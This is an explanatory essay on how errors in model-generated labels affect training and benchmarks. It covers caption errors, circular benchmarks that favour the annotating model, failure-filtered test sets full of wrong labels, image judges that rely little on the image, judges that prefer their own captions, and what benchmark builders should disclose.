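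Even accurate captions can cause errors if the model trained on them can't detect what they describe. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, an older model, on image captions from the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. After training, LLaVA-1.5 did worse on yes/no questions about which objects were present, and its descriptions mentioned more objects that weren't in the image. Its results got worse as the number of captions rose from 2,500 to 10,000.

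The researchers attribute this to Qwen mentioning details that LLaVA couldn't make out, such as a computer mouse beside a laptop. LLaVA learned to write detailed captions anyway and filled them with plausible guesses. Equally detailed human captions might have had the same effect, but the researchers didn't test them.

### Errors in captions for robots

*The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at Scale, a data-labelling company, to caption videos of people and robots handling objects. To be acceptable, a caption had to give the right action, object and source or destination, as in "Stack the green gelatin packet on top of the violet packet". Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 63.7% of its captions acceptable.

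In a cheaper version of the system, 82% of 890 failures named the wrong object, source or destination. Every failed caption for a scooping action had the right verb but the wrong container. A robot could learn systematic errors like these. About a quarter of the video segments failed in every experiment, so rerunning the captioner with a different prompt wouldn't fix them.

Choghari and colleagues warn that such errors can spread to everything trained on the captions, but they didn't train a robot to measure the effect. Their test may overstate the errors, because it sometimes rejected a caption for naming the brand of a packet that the human label called "brown". That mismatch would probably harm a robot's training less than naming the wrong packet.

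### Which training uses tolerate the errors

Premise 5, that the remaining errors are tolerable for the intended use, holds for classifiers of common objects when a loss of a point or two is acceptable, as in ranking photographs for an image search. It also holds for pre-training on captions when the alternative is poor web text or nothing.

Training on model labels fails when the labeller consistently misses or misnames something the trained model has to recognise. A driving system that can't detect riders is unsafe however well it detects cars. The value of model labels is also doubtful for detailed video work, where general-purpose captions add little, and for small models trained on descriptions of things they can't detect.

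A user can find many inherited errors by testing the trained model on a few hundred human-labelled examples of each important category, instead of relying on an average score. Correcting the training labels takes more work. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces that work by having people correct only the images on which vision-language models disagree, and reports better classifiers and lower labour costs. However, if all the models label a bus as a truck, nobody checks that label and the classifier still learns it.

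## Model labels in benchmarks

Premise 5, that the intended use tolerates the remaining errors, is harder to satisfy for a test set than for a training set. A classifier can be more accurate than its training labels, but errors in a benchmark's labels limit how accurate its scores can be, because the labels decide which answers count as right. A model that correctly answers "bus" loses a point if the label is "truck". Small errors in the scores also matter, because developers compare models whose scores are only a few points apart.

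Randomly scattered label errors do limited harm even in benchmarks. If a random 10% of labels are wrong and no model's answers match those wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 76.5% and one with 82% scores 73.8%, so the better model still ranks higher. The ranking can reverse when wrong labels lower some models' scores more than others'.

### The circularity argument

The main objection to letting a model label a benchmark for other models is that the test becomes circular:

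1. The labels decide which answers are right.
2. The annotating model makes systematic errors, and some of them remain in the labels.
3. Some of the tested models make the same errors, especially those that share a developer or training data with the annotator.
4. Such a model gains a point each time it repeats one of the annotator's mistakes, while a model that answers correctly loses one.
5. The score therefore partly measures how closely a model resembles the annotator.

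Volkov and colleagues warn of this in their paper on relabelling ImageNet. In the extreme case, the annotator itself would score close to 100% if tested with the same prompt it used for labelling, however many labels were wrong.

In the following invented example, an annotator model has labelled 1,000 items and got 100 of them wrong. Candidate A is better than candidate B, but B makes many of the same mistakes as the annotator.

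| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right, on the 900 correctly labelled items | 765 | 800 |
| Truly right, on the 100 mislabelled items | 85 | 20 |
| Repeats the annotator's mistake | 5 | 70 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 82% |
| Benchmark score | 77% | 87% |

The score is the sum of the first and third rows. A loses credit for 85 correct answers and gains credit for 5 wrong ones, while B loses credit for 20 and gains it for 70. These changes turn B's 3-point deficit into a 10-point lead.

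To restore the true order, someone has to correct the 100 bad labels. Deleting those items would still leave B ahead, with 88.9% on the remaining 900 to A's 85.0%, because it would remove the items on which B does worst.

If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, they can change a model's score by at most 10 points and the gap between two models by at most twice that. If 2% are wrong, the errors alone can't account for a lead of more than 4 points, but they could account for a lead of 1 point.

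### The reply that human labels are faulty too

Defenders of model labels can answer that people make mistakes as well, and that some models beat typical crowd workers on some tasks.

Human labels, like model labels, can make a test circular, as when EVA-02 scored points for repeating ImageNet's mistakes. Model labels with fewer errors are not necessarily fairer, because the ranking also depends on which of the tested models share those errors. Human labels favour classifiers trained on labels from the same process. Model labels may instead favour models related to the annotator, which is the greater risk in a benchmark that compares GPT, Claude and Gemini.

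Developers can test whether a benchmark favours models from its annotator's family by changing the annotator and checking whether the ranking changes. *MetaDent* (2026), a dental imaging benchmark, regenerated all its reference captions with a Qwen language model in place of GPT-OSS, and the ranking of five vision-language models stayed stable. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a text benchmark, compared GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on data from a GPT model and from a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on both datasets, but both models scored 10 to 12 points lower on the DeepSeek data, so the choice of annotator affected the scores without favouring the annotator's own family.

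These results are evidence against a large family advantage in those two benchmarks. They can't rule out mistakes that both annotators make, because those mistakes remain when one annotator is swapped for the other.

*IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), which tests whether models can extract product details from several images, has a more direct conflict because the five models that produced its labels are among the nine it scores. The developers pooled the five models' answers so that no single one dominated. A separate model then removed 23.9% of the candidate labels, and verified product data replaced some of the others. The developers also cite as evidence of fairness that no model found more than half of the labels across images. That shows the test is hard, but the test could still favour the five models that labelled it over the other four.

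### Benchmarks built from model failures

Using models to select a benchmark's items can also raise its share of wrong labels, even if people wrote all the labels. When scores on a test approach the maximum, developers often build a harder one from the items that models get wrong. A model may get an item wrong because the item is hard or because its label is wrong, and this filter keeps both kinds of item.

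Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation images, using ReImageNet's human labels to identify wrong labels. He filtered the images with 103 public classifiers at different levels of strictness and counted the wrong labels in the remaining images.

| An image stays if | Share of images kept | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
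| Four models fail (the rule behind ImageNet-D) | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The developer of a hard benchmark wants correctly labelled images with a single labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could identify. Only 11% of the images in the last row fit that description. Most of the rest have wrong labels or show several objects.

The relation behind these figures is

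θ = π × c / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels after filtering, π is their share before it, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all images that it keeps. For the strictest filter, the published counts imply that c is about 0.21, so θ is 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038, or about 61%. The same filter keeps only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images. Wrong labels accumulate because a better classifier can learn to recognise a difficult bus, but it has no good reason to call a bus a truck. Across the filters, each halving of the images kept raised the share of wrong labels by a factor of about 1.4.

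Published benchmarks also contain wrong labels. For 32% of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard that Guo could check, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong. The benchmark's developers had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

Mohammad and Younis found an even higher concentration of wrong labels in their yes/no questions about objects. At least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label on 837 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 722 of those labels wrong. Among randomly chosen questions that it could decide, it judged 6 of 218 labels wrong. A person who saw only the image and the question confirmed 32 of the 35 flagged errors that they could decide.

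ImageNet-A is an exception, with about 10% wrong labels. Its filter let the classifier choose among only 200 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own images, 2.3% remained and 24% of those had wrong labels, far below the 60% he had predicted from the other filters. People also selected clear images for ImageNet-A after the filtering. Human checks may explain a second exception, AdVQA, a set of questions chosen because they fooled models. Its developers removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Only 10.5% of its official answers had support from fewer than half the annotators, compared with 19.2% in the ordinary VQA v2.

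Keeping only the hard images whose labels people have confirmed gives a smaller test that is still difficult. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on them. People in two relabelling projects agreed that 444 of these images showed only the labelled class. The same 36 models averaged 44% on those.

### Why scores moved more than rankings

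Guo corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet photographs in two ways. The lenient method accepts both the original answers and any classes that people found in the image, and it raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict method accepts only the classes people found and leaves out images that show no ImageNet class. It raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

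The difference comes from cases where the model's answer matched a wrong label. Under strict scoring, the model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, and the two nearly cancelled out. A benchmark that adds acceptable answers without removing wrong ones will make models look better than they are.

Rankings changed less than the lenient scores did. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93 between the original ranking and the strict one. If there are no ties, that means about 96% of model pairs kept the same order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. This is probably because a wrong label usually makes most models lose a point on the same image, so their scores fall together.

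This is less reassuring for model-made labels. Of the 103 models in Guo's comparison, 81 had learned from ImageNet's labels, so most of them shared any advantage from repeating those labels' mistakes. On a benchmark labelled by a model, only the annotator and a few related models may have that advantage. Even in Guo's study, correcting the labels changed one comparison between types of model. With the original labels, matching models scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted, but with the corrected labels they scored 2.1 points higher. Two model judges had supplied the corrections for images from outside ImageNet, choosing partly from classes that a matching model had proposed. On the ImageNet photographs, where people had supplied the corrections, the shortfall only shrank, from 12.5 points to 8.4. The two comparisons use different images, so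 they don't prove that the judges' corrections favoured matching models, but that is the kind of bias to expect.

### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Many other test sets use ImageNet's classes with new pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum number of wrong labels in six of them:

1. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer.
2. On ImageNet itself, they measured how often that shared answer was wrong according to ReImageNet.
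3. On each derived set, they measured how often the shared answer differed from the official label.
4. They subtracted the first rate from the second and multiplied the result by the number of images on which the models agreed.

The models agreed on 6,801 ImageNet-V2 images, and their shared answer differed from the label on 11.15% of them. Subtracting the 4.74% error rate on ImageNet leaves 6.41%, or about 436 wrong labels.

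| Test set | Contents | Images | Estimated wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected like the originals | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that earlier models got wrong | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other depictions | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
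| CounterAnimal | Animals against different backgrounds | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, assuming that the models behave the same way on the new images as on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for sketches, and more so for photographs chosen because models misclassify them. If the two models share more mistakes on such images, the method counts the extra shared mistakes as wrong labels. It also misses wrong labels on images where the models disagree, so the true numbers could be higher or lower than the estimates. For ImageNet-A, the estimate of 5.8% is compatible with the 10% that Guo's volunteer found.

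### Judges that barely use the picture

Some benchmarks ask for descriptions or open answers, which a program can't match to a label. A model often grades these responses instead, and its grade has the same role as a label.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave model judges a question about an image and two answers, and measured how often the judges chose the answer people preferred. Guessing would score 50%. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On another, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

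The judges tended to choose whichever answer gave more information. One question was about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. The judge chose an answer that invented a name, although the same model answered that the name was unknown when given the question directly. Across the main models, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when people had preferred the less informative answer. Such cases made up about a third of the first benchmark. When Zou and colleagues raised their share to half, accuracy fell to around 55%.

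Longer answers explain only part of this. After the researchers equalised the lengths, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59 points to 45. Accuracy improved by up to 9.8 points when the judge first corrected both answers against the image, then compared them with the corrected version. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because the judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o decided which answers were more informative.

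Newer judges still miss many errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in good answers, such as changing a red car to a blue one, and had people check the changes. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges. When the models scored answers about images one at a time, 25 to 48% of the mistakes left the score unchanged, depending on the model and prompt. When the models compared the flawed answer with the original, they failed to choose the original in only 12 to 23% of cases.

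Khan and colleagues recommend comparison for this reason, but their control results weaken the case for it. Some of their changes, such as paraphrases, were meant to be harmless, so the judges should have rated both versions equally. By the paper's definition of the measure, the judges still chose the original 77 to 88% of the time, about as often as when the other version contained a real mistake. Either these changes made the answers slightly worse, or the judges were partly responding to something other than errors.

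Research on video judges is scarcer, as *PlaylistEval* (2026) notes. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had models rate answers about short videos from 1 to 5. Two older models, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID, gave most answers a 4, whatever their quality. Their agreement with the study's reference ratings, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was close to zero. GPT-4o reached 0.60 in its best category. Showing GPT-4o the weaker judges' reviews before it decided generally made its ratings worse.

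The reference ratings came from a debate between language models that read a correct answer but didn't see the video. One of them was GPT-4o in text-only mode, so some of GPT-4o's apparent reliability may come from agreement with itself.

### Favouritism towards related models

A judge that gives its own captions high scores may be biased, or it may simply write good captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, separated the two by having 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions:

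1. They averaged the scores that each judge gave to each caption writer, which produced a 12-by-12 table.
2. They rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, so that a lenient judge no longer stood out.
3. They rescaled each writer's scores in the same way, so that a good writer no longer stood out.
4. What remained showed which judges rated a writer unusually high compared with the other judges.

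All 12 models favoured their own captions. The bias ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption describing beehives and a beekeeper, although the photograph showed neither. Most of the other judges gave that caption a lower score than they usually gave.

The bias extended to some related models. Four models built on Qwen language models tended to favour one another, with positive scores in 9 of 12 pairings. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models that had inherited parts of its training. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they have no obvious connection, so excluding models from the same developer won't remove all of the bias.

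These numbers measure how unusual a judge's rating is, not how many points it adds to a score, because the rescaling can magnify small differences. For text, *Play Favorites* (2025) gives a better sense of the practical effect. GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher, and a judge's bias towards itself was comparable to the 0.02-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias that small matters only when two models are nearly tied, which is common on leaderboards.

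A weighted combination of five judge models reduced the self-preference score to 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one collection of captions and slightly less well on another. Koyama and colleagues studied only captions, so the results don't show how much models related to the annotator gain on a benchmark with fixed labels.

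### What a benchmark should disclose

Readers need enough information to tell whether wrong labels could explain a difference between two scores. A benchmark with model-made labels should publish:

- The annotating model's exact version and settings, and its original answers. Volkov and colleagues warn that the outputs of closed models aren't repeatable and that the models may become unavailable.
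- The full prompt, including the label set and any definitions. Guo prints the instructions that his judges received, which tell them to count a label as correct if any clearly visible object matches it.
- Which of the tested models labelled, filtered or graded the items, and which are close relatives of those that did.
- The results of a human check on a random sample, by people who didn't see the model's labels. The report should include the items they couldn't decide. Guo's volunteer marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images "unclear", so the 10% error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how one counts them.
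- The error rate by class or type of question. Mohammad and Younis estimate that 1% of the labels are wrong for ordinary questions from VQA v2, but 10% for questions from OpenImages about absent objects that the scene suggests.
- Scores on both the original and the corrected labels, where corrections exist.

A check of 300 random items that finds 10% wrong labels has a margin of about 3.4 points either way. That is precise enough to warn readers not to rely on small gaps between models, but the sample has too few items per class to reveal a systematic error, such as every bus being labelled "truck". Developers who can't check every class can start with the classes that the annotating model confuses most often and report those results separately from the random sample.
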